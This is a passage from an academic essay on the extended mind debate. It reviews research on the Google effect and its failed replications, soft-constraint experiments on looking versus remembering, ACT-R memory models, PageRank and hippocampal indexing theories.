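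People seem to have reasoned this way. They saved the most difficult pairs, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they used what they had saved. Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the expected benefit of a hint falls as the chance of unaided recall rises. The result is compatible with the finding that feelings of knowing and findability are unrelated. Findability concerns how easily a search would succeed, but the benefit of searching also depends on how likely the person is to be right without it, so an easy search adds nothing if she already knows the answer.

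People lost 3 points each time they used help, even if there was nothing to show, so they had a reason to remember which pairs they had saved. Otto likewise does better if he remembers roughly what his notebook covers.

### The Google effect

People may put less effort into remembering something if they can look it up later. The best-known evidence comes from *Google effects on memory*, a 2011 paper in the journal Science by the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. Wegner had earlier studied transactive memory, in which people divide up what they need to remember and keep track of who knows what, and the paper extends the idea to computers. Its four experiments test quite different things, and some results have held up much better than others.

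Experiment 1 tested whether not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet. Participants answered a block of easy or hard questions, then did a version of the Stroop task. They pressed a key to show whether each word was red or blue, while keeping a six-digit number in mind. People tend to be slower at naming a word's colour if its meaning catches their attention. Participants responded more slowly to computer-related words than to other words. The slowdown for "Google" and "Yahoo", compared with the brand names "Target" and "Nike", was larger after hard questions.

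The other experiments concern what people remember. In Experiment 2, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased recalled more of them, and telling people to remember the statements made no clear difference. In Experiment 3, each person learned that the computer had saved some statements and erased others, and later recognised the erased ones best. In Experiment 4, the computer put each statement into one of several folders with plain names such as "FACTS" and "DATA". People remembered the folder more often than the statement.

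In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments*, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated Experiment 1 with 104 people and then another 130, and found no significant effect. Sparrow replied that Camerer and colleagues had changed the design by showing people each word several times and giving them one number to remember per block, whereas the original participants had a new number for every word. Sparrow also said the computer terms were out of date, since the original experiment had run in 2006. This last point is fair, but Camerer and colleagues had asked the original team for materials and received none.

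Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, repeated Experiment 1 with changes that took these criticisms into account. He chose up-to-date German words, showed each one only once and gave people a new number before every word. He tested 117 people and analysed the 89 who were no older than 44, because the original participants had been students. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. After easy questions, the averages were 901 and 830. The difference was therefore larger after easy questions, the opposite of what the original result would lead one to expect. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet 57 of the 78 people who answered a later question said they would normally look up a hard question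 online. People may well turn to the internet when they don't know something, even if not knowing doesn't automatically make them think of it.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. The paper's supplement gives 46 participants, but its authors later said there were 69, and neither number fits all the statistics. The paper doesn't explain why the main comparison used just four words. Each person saw each word only once per block, so the result for those four rests on very few responses, and it would be easy to find a chance pattern by choosing different words. There is now little reason to believe the result of Experiment 1.

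The effect of saving has replicated better. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) tested the difference between saved and deleted information, the subject of Experiments 2 and 3. In its first experiment, participants whose practice phase showed that saving was reliable remembered deleted information better than saved information. Those who learned in practice that saving was unreliable showed no such difference. A second experiment found the effect again with reliable saving, across ten topics of trivia. None of these three replications tested Experiment 4, so the claim that people remember where a fact is better than the fact itself has less support.

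Reliability is also one of Clark's trust and access conditions for counting an external store as part of a person's mind. The condition has some psychological interest because, in Schooler and Storm's work, people seem to put less into their own memories only when they have reason to rely on the computer. But a sensible person would do the same with a tool that wasn't part of her mind.

Gong and Yang's (2024) meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect, but the comparisons measure very different things. Some test whether a nearby smartphone interferes with working memory, others whether people understand texts better on paper or on screen, and others how highly people rate their own intelligence. The results range from an effect of 0.85 standard deviations in one direction to 4.38 in the other, and we can't learn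 from their average how much people forget when they expect to look something up. Gong and Yang included only published work and judged publication bias from how symmetrical a plot looked. Their reference list includes neither of the failed replications of Experiment 1. The meta-analysis therefore does little to change the conclusions drawn from the individual studies.

### What a few hundred milliseconds can do

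In these studies, people usually had time to think about what they knew. Many choices between memory and an external store are much quicker, such as whether to glance at a recipe again before measuring the flour. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, studied these quick choices by asking 72 students to program a simulated video recorder. A window below the recorder showed the start time, end time, day and channel of each television show. One group of 24 could see these details throughout. For another 24, grey boxes covered the details, and the students had to click on a box to see what was under it. The remaining 24 had boxes too, but first had to memorise the details and pass a test. All the students continued until they had programmed each of four shows correctly twice in a row.

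Gray and Fu estimated how long each way of getting a detail takes. Glancing at visible information takes about 500 milliseconds, and moving the mouse to a box and clicking takes 1,000 to 1,500. Recalling a detail takes 500 to 1,000 milliseconds if it is half learned and 100 to 300 if it is well learned. If people use whatever is quickest, students who must click a box to see the details and haven't memorised them should often rely on weak memories and make the most mistakes.

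The students who had memorised the details needed significantly fewer attempts than either other group. Those with boxes and no memorising needed the most on average, though not significantly more than those who could see all the details. Gray and Fu also found that three quarters of the students with boxes and no memorising abandoned a setting before it was right and had to come back to it at least once, compared with half of those who could see the details and 42 per cent of those who had memorised them. Students with boxes opened an average of 1.31 boxes per successful attempt, although each show had four details. A second experiment tracked the eyes of eight students who could see all the details, and they looked at them about 4.3 times as often as the other students had opened boxes.

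Students could have avoided these mistakes by checking the settings against the window before finishing, and each wrong attempt kept them in the experiment longer. They still relied on imperfect memory instead of clicking to see the correct information, apparently because the click took a fraction of a second longer.

In 2006, Gray, Sims and colleagues, in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, tested this explanation with a simpler task. People copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks from one window to another, taking the blocks from a third. Only one window was visible at a time, so people had to decide how much of the pattern to memorise at each look. In one experiment, the researchers made the pattern harder to reach by shrinking the button that uncovered it from 260 pixels across to 8. The average number of looks per pattern fell from 5.1 to 3.5. In another, they varied only the delay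 before the pattern appeared:

| Delay (milliseconds) | Looks per pattern | Length of first look (milliseconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1,603 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 1,702 | 2.39 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 1,929 | 2.49 |
| 800 | 3.7 | 2,392 | 2.94 |
| 1,600 | 3.5 | 3,614 | 3.11 |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 4,634 | 3.58 |

As the delay grew, people looked less often, studied the pattern for longer and remembered more of it. The change is steady across the six groups, which is stronger evidence than a difference between any two of them. In another experiment, Gray and colleagues estimated a difference of about 46 milliseconds between two conditions, which was too small to have a significant effect.

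Making information slightly harder to look up can also affect what people remember afterwards. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, gave 172 students a similar task with 12 pictures of everyday objects. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the pattern. These students looked less often and did worse on the copying, but remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test later. In another experiment, people who were made to look as often as possible but were warned about the test almost completely made up for the harm to their memory. So people can rely on the screen without remembering much less, provided they also mean to learn.

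### Clark's hypothesis of cognitive impartiality

In *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark draws on Gray's research to support what he calls the hypothesis of cognitive impartiality. According to this hypothesis, how people solve a problem depends on the time and effort that the available operations take, normally with no special preference for recalling over looking or moving, or for information in the head over information in the world. Clark thinks that if the process that selects these operations doesn't favor those inside the skull, a theory of cognition shouldn't treat the skull as an important boundary either.

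According to a rival hypothesis in psychology, the minimum memory hypothesis, people prefer to remember less even when looking takes longer. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) found that people copying blocks often looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. Looking twice took 3 seconds, compared with 1.5 for remembering both from one look. Gray and colleagues point out that people used the quicker method only near the end, when they had seen the pattern many times. By then they may have learned much of it, so the 1.5 seconds may leave out most of the time they had spent memorising.

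Gray and colleagues concede that their experiments don't rule out a weaker preference for sparing memory, so they built a computer model with no such preference. In each round, the model selected how many of the missing blocks to memorise, from one to all of them. Each operation took a realistic amount of time, such as 185 milliseconds to shift attention. The model could also forget blocks, and it then lost the time used to memorise them. Over many trials, a learning procedure found the choices that completed the pattern fastest for each delay. The model's results closely fitted those of the human participants. This is good evidence that time alone can explain people's choices in this task, though a model with a slight preference for sparing memory might fit nearly as well.

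The students who could see everything in the video recorder experiment are a harder case for Clark. Looking was estimated to be at least as quick for them as recalling a weak memory, yet they made more mistakes than those who had memorised the details. In the eye-tracking experiment, students seldom looked at the details while they were changing a setting or just afterwards. Gray and Fu suggest that some memories happened to come to mind faster than a glance, and that students were complacent about their memories or felt that they knew the value they had just set. If complacency is the reason, they trusted their memories too much. That would give inner storage a kind of special status, based on trust rather than effort.

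The experiments also cover only a small part of the choice between stores. Gray and colleagues apply their hypothesis to routines that last between a third of a second and three seconds, and they allow that training or a deliberate strategy can override it. Otto takes longer than that to find a page. Ferguson, McLean and Risko's participants said "I don't know" more often when saying so meant extra work, so they were not just minimising time. Clark could reply that he requires only that people ignore where information is stored, and curiosity might be one of the things they weigh. But the more things he allows people to weigh, the harder the hypothesis is to test. The evidence supports a modest version of it, in which people doing quick and familiar tasks choose between looking and remembering largely by how long each takes.

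Even this modest version supports one of Clark's earlier claims. Gray and Fu think people select these quick operations without deliberating, since deliberating would take longer than doing one. A student who glances at the channel number probably doesn't first form the belief that the window contains it. Clark says the same about Otto and his notebook. His claim is more plausible for a glance at a screen than for a search through pages, but the glance shows that using an external store doesn't always require a thought about the store.

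People can choose impartially between memory and a screen without the screen being part of their minds. Similarly, a commuter might walk or take the bus depending only on which is quicker that morning, but nobody would conclude that the bus is part of her body.

### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa have a general objection to arguments of this kind, set out at length in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). They accuse defenders of the extended mind of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to reason that because something interacts closely with a cognitive process, it must be part of that process. Their example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which expands and contracts with the temperature of the room and affects that temperature in turn by switching the air conditioning on and off. But the expansion still happens only in the strip. Likewise, a student's memory and a grey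 box may affect each other every second even if the box is only a cause of the student's thinking and not part of it.

Some critics of the parity argument hold that a part of a cognitive system need not do anything cognitive. An air conditioning system includes a thermostat and wiring, but neither cools the air. Someone could therefore agree that a person and her phone form a system for answering questions, but deny that any thinking happens in the phone.

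Clark replies that he never meant that a notebook or pencil starts to think when someone picks it up. A single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, but neuroscientists still count its activity as part of seeing. On his view, an item counts if it contributes in the right way to a larger cognitive process. This answers the complaint that notebooks don't think, but it doesn't settle which contributions are of the right kind. The oxygen in Inga's blood also contributes to her remembering, and nobody counts it as part of her memory. To exclude the oxygen and include the notebook, Clark has to appeal to the role that stored information plays, and so to the parity argument again, because the studies of choice can't show which contributions are of the right kind.

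The philosopher Richard Menary gives a different reply in *Attacking the Bounds of Cognition* (2006). He thinks Adams and Aizawa imagine a complete thinker inside the head who is then connected to a tool. In his view, some thinking consists of using the tool, as when someone does long multiplication on paper, so there is no complete inner process for the paper to be connected to. This fairly describes how most people do long multiplication. But an opponent can accept that most people couldn't do the sum without paper and still say that the thinking consists of what their brains do before and after each mark. Menary has shown that the extended view needn't commit the fallacy, but he hasn't shown that the view is true.

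### Rupert's case for the embedded view

The philosopher Robert Rupert makes the opponent's position more precise in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He defends the embedded view, arguing that it can explain the same results as the extended view with less change to how psychologists and everyone else think about the mind. Unless the extended view explains something more, he sees no reason to accept the larger change.

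The embedded view easily fits Gray's experiments. The model in the blocks task divides what people do into shifting attention, moving the mouse, clicking, memorising and recalling. A person does all of these with her own brain and body. She looks at the pattern on the screen and has to wait out the delay. Gray and Fu even accept the criticism that their title is misleading, because information taken in from a screen is then in the head. If people are impartial between remembering and looking, they are impartial between two activities of the same organism, and it doesn't follow that the screen is more than an object in either activity.

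Rupert's other main argument is that psychologists need a subject that lasts, because they want to explain how a person learns, develops and differs from other people. If a new cognitive system formed whenever someone picked up a phone or put it down, it would be hard to say whose abilities had changed. In the blocks experiments, for example, Gray and colleagues left out the first ten trials because people needed about that many to adjust to the delay. It is natural to say that the same person adapted to a new screen, and that description treats the person and the screen as separate things.

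Clark answers that psychologists can study both the lasting organism and the temporary systems it forms with its surroundings. He agrees that the brain usually does the most to create these systems, and describes cognition as centred on the organism but not confined to it. He also warns that people who treat everything outside the skin as mere input may overlook how closely inner and outer operations fit together. The warning is useful, but defenders of the embedded view can accept it too. Gray and colleagues, for example, measured in milliseconds how people combine looking with remembering, without having to decide whether the screen was part of anyone's mind.

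Clark's reply weakens the argument about lasting subjects, because a temporary system, such as a conversation or a football team, can still be worth studying. It does not affect the argument about explanation. Rupert is right that the embedded view accounts for everything people did in these experiments. That view also requires a smaller change to common sense, but it is a further question whether this makes it the better theory. Clark thinks common sense about the mind is partly a prejudice in favour of placing the mind inside the skull.

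No pattern of choices could have separated the two views. If people had strongly preferred their own memories and looked at the screen only as a last resort, defenders of the extended view could still have said that the screen was part of people's thinking when they used it. If people had always preferred the screen, defenders of the embedded view could have said that it was a very convenient tool. Someone might also rather picture a map than recite directions to herself, though everyone agrees that both would take place in her mind. So a preference for memory over a screen can't show that only the memory is part of her mind, and the lack of a preference can't show that both are.

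## Searching memory, an index and the web

Once Inga, Greta and Walter have each chosen a store, they still have to find the museum's address in it. Inga's brain, Greta's guidebook and the web each hold too much for anyone to search item by item. Lindsay and Norman (1972), in *The structure of memory*, point out that brains, library catalogues and computer stores share this difficulty. Storing information is usually easy, but retrieving a particular piece of it is harder.

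### Halving the possibilities

Simon, who compared long-term memory to an indexed library, also estimated how fast such an index could work. Suppose a person can recognise 50,000 patterns and identifies one through a series of yes-or-no tests, each ruling out half of the remaining patterns. She needs about 16 tests, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. At 10 milliseconds per test, this takes 160 milliseconds.

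Greta can use the same method on paper. Suppose her guidebook has an alphabetical street index with 8,500 entries. She opens it in the middle, sees whether the name she wants comes earlier or later, and then does the same with the half that could contain it. She will never need more than 14 comparisons, whereas reading from the beginning would take more than 4,000 on average. An index twice as long would require only one more comparison.

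The searches take almost the same number of steps, but Greta has to look at the page for each of hers. Gray and Fu estimated that a glance takes about 500 milliseconds, so 14 glances would take seven seconds, not counting the time to turn pages. That is more than 40 times Simon's figure. In practice she would be faster, since someone looking for Amsterdam Avenue opens an index near the front.

Simon's figure is an estimate of what a series of tests could achieve, not a measurement of what the brain does. It also concerns recognition, while Inga has to recall something that isn't in front of her. She starts with the thought of the museum and has to get from there to whatever she has stored with it. Similarly, Greta finds a name in the index to read what is printed beside it.

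Memory and the index differ more when the answer is missing. Lindsay and Norman ask their readers for Beethoven's telephone number, a question people dismiss at once because he died before there were telephones. People also decline to search their memory for Hemingway's number, although he could have had one. Lindsay and Norman conclude that people analyse a question quickly, and mostly unconsciously, to judge whether a search is worth starting. Greta, however, has to search her index to learn that it omits a street. She has to find the place where the name should be, which takes about as many comparisons as finding a listed name.

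### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

When Walter types "museum modern art", the search engine looks the words up in an inverted index, which its computers built earlier by reading through the web. For each word, the index lists all the pages that contain it. This reverses the arrangement of a web page, which is a list of words. If "museum" occurs on pages 3, 8, 15 and 40, and "modern" on pages 8, 9 and 40, comparing the two lists shows that only pages 8 and 40 contain both. The index at the back of a book is a small inverted index, except that a person chooses which words to include and the reader does the searching.

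Millions of pages may contain all of Walter's words, so the engine also has to rank them. *Google and the Mind* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Firl, 2007) explains the best-known method, PageRank, which is part of Google's search engine. A link to a page is a sign that the page is important, and a link from an important page is a better sign than a link from an obscure one. PageRank therefore divides each page's importance equally among the pages it links to, and a page's importance is the sum of the shares it receives. This gives the equation *p* = *Mp*, where *p* lists the importance of every page and *M* lists the share that each page passes to each of the others.

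This definition has a solution, even though it looks circular. Imagine a web with only four pages. A museum's home page links to its exhibition page, which links back to the home page and also to a blog. The blog links to a café's page, which links to the museum's home page. The home page and the exhibition page each have an importance of one third, and the blog and the café's page each have one sixth. The exhibition page and the café's page both have a single incoming link, but the exhibition page scores twice as high because its link comes from a more important page. A page's PageRank is also the share of visits it would get from someone who clicked on links at random for a very long time. They would make a third of their visits to the exhibition page and a sixth to the café's page.

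Griffiths and colleagues relate matching and ranking to Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability that a page is the one Walter needs is proportional to how likely people were to need it anyway, multiplied by how well it fits his query. They describe most search engines as treating all pages that contain the query's words as fitting equally well and all other pages as not fitting at all, so importance decides the order of the matching pages. Search engines have become more elaborate since, but this division between general importance and fit to the query is useful because a standard model of memory has it too.

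### How past use affects recall

The model belongs to ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson and others developed. It gives each stored fact a level of activation:

activation = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + …) + support from current cues

Each *t* is the time since one past use of the fact, *d* determines how quickly the effect of a use fades, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers usually set *d* to 0.5, so each use contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age (Brasoveanu, 2015, *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*). Retrieval time falls exponentially as activation rises.

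Suppose Inga used the museum's address 1, 4 and 16 hours ago. These uses contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25, a total of 1.75. After another 100 hours without thinking about the address, the same uses are 101, 104 and 116 hours old and contribute only about 0.29 in total. If her cues stay the same, retrieval time is inversely proportional to this total, because the exponential cancels out the logarithm. She therefore takes about six times as long, so a retrieval that took 200 milliseconds before now takes about 1.2 seconds. Finding an entry in Greta's printed index takes just as long after 100 idle hours as it did before.

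Inga may also fail to recall the address at all. In ACT-R, a fact's activation varies randomly from moment to moment, and the fact comes to mind only if its activation is above a threshold. With a typical amount of variation and a threshold of 0 on the scale used here, her chance of recalling the address would fall from about 80 per cent to about 4 per cent, even though it is still stored in her memory.

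Cues can make up for disuse. In Brasoveanu's account, the strength of a cue is the logarithm of how much more likely a person is to need the fact when the cue is present. If a friend's mention of the museum is the only cue and makes Inga six times as likely to need the address, it adds ln 6, or about 1.8, which almost exactly cancels the effect of the 100 idle hours. When there are several cues, they share her attention, so each counts for less. A weak cue still helps Inga a little, but "MoMA" doesn't help Greta if her index lists only the museum's full name.

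The model resembles a search engine. It uses Inga's past use of a fact to estimate how likely she is to need it in general, much as a search engine uses a web page's importance. It then uses the cues to estimate how well the fact fits the present situation. Because the model works with logarithms, it adds the two estimates instead of multiplying them as in Bayes' rule. Unlike the model, which relies on Inga's own history for the general estimate, PageRank relies on links that other people have made.

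This is one of many models of memory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, others explain forgetting through interference from later events or changes in a person's cues. Kahana, Diamond and Aka (2022), in *Laws of Human Memory*, propose five regularities that any theory should explain. The history of use in Anderson's equation deals directly with two of them, that people remember recent items better and repeated items better. It doesn't by itself explain why people recall the beginning of a list so well.

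### Library loans, headlines and forgetting

Anderson and Robert Milson argued in 1989 that past use matters because it helps predict what a person will need, and a good memory makes most available whatever its owner is most likely to need. To estimate that likelihood, they adapted a mathematical model of library loans, in which some books are in more demand than others and demand rises and falls faster for some than for others. A book borrowed five times last month is probably still popular, but one borrowed five times in a single month ten years ago was probably a passing fashion. Applied to memories, the model predicts that frequent and recent use should both make a memory easier to retrieve, and that the spacing of the uses should also matter.

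Anderson and Milson also specified when the search stops. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory, *G* the gain from retrieving the right one, and *C* the cost of considering one more. The search goes through memories from the most to the least likely and stops when *C* is greater than *pG*. If *G* is 100 times *C*, the search stops when the next memory has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the right one.

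Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, wrote that this use of library statistics was only an analogy, because the demands on a library differ from those on human memory. They added that the mathematics had led some readers, including Simon, to suspect that the predictions came from the model's extra assumptions and not from the environment. They therefore counted real demands on memory in three records: two years of New York Times headlines, adults' speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's own e-mail.

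A name in a headline, for instance, requires a reader to remember who the person is. For each record, they asked how an item's appearances over 100 days, or 100 utterances, predicted whether it would appear in the next one. In the headlines, a word that had appeared on half of the days had about a one in two chance of appearing on the following day. The odds of an item appearing also fell steadily with the time since its last appearance, and a power function, in which the odds are proportional to time raised to a negative exponent, fitted all three records closely:

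| Record | Demand on memory | Size of the negative exponent | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | A word appears | 0.73 | 99.3% |
| Speech to children | An adult uses a word | 0.77 | 98.4% |
| E-mail | A particular person writes | 0.83 | 98.6% |

An exponent of 0.73 means that a word's odds of appearing in the headlines are less than a fifth as high 50 days after its last appearance as they are after 5 days. Human forgetting has the same general shape. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory for nonsense syllables at delays from 20 minutes to 31 days. A power function fits his data well, though with an exponent of only 0.126. Anderson and Schooler expected the shape to match but not the exponent, because how well a person remembers something isn't the same quantity as the odds that she will need it.

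They also found a subtler match. A word that had appeared twice close together was more likely to come up again soon than a word whose two appearances were widely spaced, but less likely to come up again after a long gap. People's recall shows the same pattern after spaced and unspaced study. This is better evidence than the general shape of the curve, because far fewer explanations would predict it.

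Anderson's encyclopedia article *Rational Analysis* (2025) reports the criticism that models of this kind are "just-so" stories, in which theorists invent an environment to suit their data. The headline counts partly address that criticism because they come from real headlines. But Anderson also says that the early records were too small to predict the results of memory experiments precisely. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) addresses this problem with much larger sets of Twitter messages and Reddit comments, which led to changes in the model.

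Anderson and Milson found that the demands on a library and on a memory are similar. This doesn't show that a library and a brain find things in similar ways, as the parity argument requires. Loan statistics describe what borrowers want, and a librarian normally leaves a book on the same shelf when it becomes popular.

### The first word that comes to mind

Griffiths and colleagues looked for a similarity of that kind. They showed 50 people 21 letters, one at a time, and asked for the first word that came to mind beginning with each letter. Everyone did this twice. A letter resembles a simple search query because a word either begins with it or doesn't. The answers therefore show which of the matching words are most prominent in memory. For the letter C, people said "cat" 26 times and "car" 8 times.

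To calculate PageRank, the researchers needed a network of words instead of web pages. They used an existing collection of associations to 5,018 words, and linked each word to the words it had made people think of. They ranked the words for each letter by PageRank and by two simpler measures: associate frequency, which is the number of words that make people think of a given word, and word frequency, which is how often the word occurs in a large body of text. After leaving out words that came up only once and words outside the network, they had 1,017 answers to predict.

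PageRank predicted the answers best. Half of them were in the top 8.3 per cent of its list for their letter, compared with the top 10 per cent for associate frequency and the top 29.1 per cent for word frequency. Using a larger body of text improved the word frequency figure to 19 per cent. When PageRank and associate frequency ranked an answer differently, PageRank ranked it higher 59 per cent of the time.

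PageRank's lead over word frequency is large. Its lead over associate frequency is much smaller, and it shrank to 55 per cent of answers when the researchers took into account how often people gave each associate. Most of the success therefore comes from counting associations, and only a little from PageRank's distinctive idea that some links count for more than others. The ranking also has some clear misses, such as putting "cold" first for C when nobody said it.

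Another problem with treating this as evidence that memory works like Google is that the network itself came from people's memories. Asking someone what "kitten" makes her think of already tests retrieval, so the experiment uses one kind of recall to predict another. Griffiths and colleagues accept that their conclusion about memory depends on the network accurately showing how people's minds represent words.

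Even if the PageRank account is accurate, they show that two different processes could produce the same result. Activation might spread from every word to its associates at the same time, until each word's activation settles at a level proportional to its PageRank. Or a person's thoughts might wander from one word to the next along random associations, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651. If she sees the letter C, her thoughts wander until they reach a word that begins with it. Both processes favour words with high PageRank. The experiment can't show which of them happens in the brain, or whether either resembles what Google's computers do.

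### Foraging for links and for words

Walter still has to choose among the search results. In *SNIF-ACT*, Fu and Pirolli model how people make such choices, using ideas from ACT-R and information foraging theory, which compares looking for information to an animal looking for food. The wording of a link has an "information scent", a hint of whether the page behind it will be useful. In the model, activation spreads between the words of the link and the user's goal, and more activation means a stronger scent. The simulated user examines links in sequence and decides whether to click on one or go back to the previous page. An early version fitted the behaviour of only four people, who did two tasks each.

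The memory model here describes Walter's own judgement, for example that "Plan your visit" will probably lead to an address, rather than how a distant computer finds the page. Fu and Pirolli therefore give us reason to think that people use their memories at every click, as a defender of the embedded view would have said.

Psychologists have also used foraging to explain recall. When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to name them in clusters, such as pets and then African animals. In *Human Memory Search*, Davelaar and Raaijmakers divide a search of memory into starting, continuing and stopping, and compare recall experiments with the behaviour of foraging animals. A bird does best if it leaves a bush once the next berry there would take longer to find than its average time per berry for the whole area, including flights between bushes. A person naming animals could follow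 a similar rule. If she averages one animal every four seconds, she should move on from pets when the next pet would take longer than that.

People's timing is roughly what this rule predicts, and some psychologists took that as evidence that people decide when to leave a cluster. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, in *Human memory search as a random walk in a semantic network*, found that moving at random from one association to the next produces the same results without any such decision. Most associations of "hamster" lead to other pets, so a random search stays among pets for a while, until it happens to follow a link that leads elsewhere. Abbott and colleagues consider this the simpler account, and it closely resembles the random clicking that defines PageRank. The same pattern of pauses fits both accounts, though they describe very different processes.

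### An index in the brain

Some neuroscientists think that the brain contains something like an index. In 1986, Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed the hippocampal memory indexing theory. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. According to the theory, the details of an event leave traces in many parts of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the hippocampus keeps a record of which traces belong together. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes the hippocampus as an index that reactivates these traces, not a warehouse that stores them. When Inga remembers a visit to the museum, a small group of hippocampal cells brings back the paintings, the voices and the taste of the coffee together.

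Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Key-value memory in the brain*. In a key-value memory, each item has a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is its content. The paper compares keys to the index of a book, which helps readers find a subject but contains nothing about it. The system compares a query with the keys and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

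Suppose three keys match a query with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A common way to turn the scores into weights is to raise the number *e* to the power of each score, then divide each result by their total. This gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best match contributes most to the result, but the other two items also contribute. Greta's index gives her whole pages, not a weighted mixture of them.

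Separate keys are useful because finding a memory and storing its contents have different requirements. Inga's memories of two visits to the same museum must have very similar contents if both are to be accurate. A system that searched by content alone could easily confuse them, but very different keys would keep them apart. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of birds that hide food. Across more than 100 hiding places, each act of hiding food had its own pattern of activity in the hippocampus, even when a bird reused a spot, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food.

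They also cite an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze with fear only in that setting, but a week later they froze in a different one too. Briefly returning them to the original setting restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus. Gershman and colleagues interpret this reminder as a cue that matches the right key. This fits their theory well, but the experiment shows only that the hippocampus is necessary for the effect, which could be true for other reasons.

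On their view, people forget mainly because they can't find what they have stored. In one study, people learned the locations of words. Over time they could recall fewer locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before. This is more like losing an index entry than like ink fading on a page. Gershman and colleagues go further and say that no decisive evidence shows the brain ever permanently loses anything it has stored. Such evidence is hard to imagine, since someone can always suggest that the right cue would bring back a missing memory.

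The comparison with a book is imperfect. Greta can read her index, notice the entries on either side of the museum, and learn from them, but Gershman and colleagues argue that people can't recall their own keys at all. Their evidence includes the feeling of knowing. The psychologist Lynne Reder found that people could say whether they knew the answer to a trivia question faster than they could give it. A match between the question and a key would explain this, because people could tell from the match that there is something to find before they find it. It would also explain why making the words of a question more familiar can raise the feeling of knowing without improving recall.

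If this is right, the brain has an index in the hippocampus, but Inga doesn't consult it to find out where her memories are, so the theory doesn't revive Fodor's regress of having to remember where to look. Greta and Otto do consult something, so they differ from Inga in how they search as well as where.

The word "index" fits the brain only loosely, however. According to *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026), the brain probably doesn't search every key to retrieve a memory, and nobody has found a memory there with numbered addresses like a computer's. *AI Meets Brain* also describes a finding that activity in the hippocampus during learning predicted how precisely people stored details, but successful retrieval depended more on the prefrontal cortex and on the strength of the traces in the neocortex.

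### What shared mathematics proves

Someone could take these models as support for the parity argument. If the same equations describe remembering and searching the web, it might seem arbitrary to call only one of them thinking.

But PageRank's equation applies to many things. Researchers in the 1970s used essentially the same method to rank scientific publications by their citations. Love recounts in *How a CogSci undergrad invented PageRank three years before Google* that he published an identical algorithm in 1995 as a cognitive science student. He and his colleagues used it to measure how central a feature is to a concept, such as how much our idea of a robin depends on its being able to fly. We wouldn't conclude from this shared method that a ranking of journals remembers anything. Similarly, Gershman and colleagues show that their key-value equations also describe the attention mechanism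 in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, but this doesn't mean that the hippocampus is a transformer.

A better explanation for the similarity is that memory, indexes and web search all have to find a few useful items among many, quickly and with imperfect clues, and there may be only a few good ways to do it. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water, although a shark is a fish with gills and a dolphin is a mammal with lungs. Anderson calls this kind of explanation rational analysis and says it assumes little about how the mind carries out its computations. Anderson and Schooler describe memories as being considered one at a time, but they add that equivalent parallel processes exist and that they prefer a parallel model.

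A functionalist may reply that the parity argument doesn't require the same mechanism, just as mousetraps don't all need a spring. If memory is whatever solves the problem of finding stored information when a person needs it, then a common problem with common solutions is what the argument needs. This reply has some force, because it shows that a science of retrieval could cover both brains and search engines, and that the likeness between them is more than a metaphor.

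It also sets a very low standard, because at this level of description a library with a catalogue solves the problem too, whoever is using it. The models show what brains, books and search engines have in common, but most of them leave out the details that determine whether Otto's notebook plays the role of a memory for him.

### Speed, practice and unbidden recall

Parallel search doesn't separate brains from external stores, though the brain supposedly searches its memories all at once while a reader goes through an index one entry at a time. Simon's 16 tests follow one another, and so do the steps of a wandering thought. ACT-R searches many memories in parallel but retrieves only one at a time. A search engine can divide a query among many computers that work simultaneously, though Walter reads the results one by one. Even if only brains searched in parallel, that wouldn't tell us much,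 because a person whose memory worked through its contents in sequence would still be remembering, just as Lucy still has beliefs despite her slow connection to them.

Retrieval also changes a memory, whereas Greta's index stays the same when she looks up a street. Brasoveanu counts each access to a fact as another use of it, which raises its activation. Suppose Inga recalls the address after her 100 idle hours. An hour later, the new use contributes 1 to the total and the three old ones still contribute about 0.29. Recalling the address now takes her about 1.4 times as long as it did at the start, instead of six times.

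Some external stores do change with use. A notebook may fall open at a page its owner often reads, and a search engine can move a page up its results when many people click on it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that research on memory could show engineers how to combine past use with links. So this difference depends on a store's design, not its location. Still, Inga's memory adjusts to what she uses, whereas a search engine may adjust mostly to what millions of strangers use. Otto's notebook contains only what matters to him, but most of its contents don't become easier or harder to find with use.

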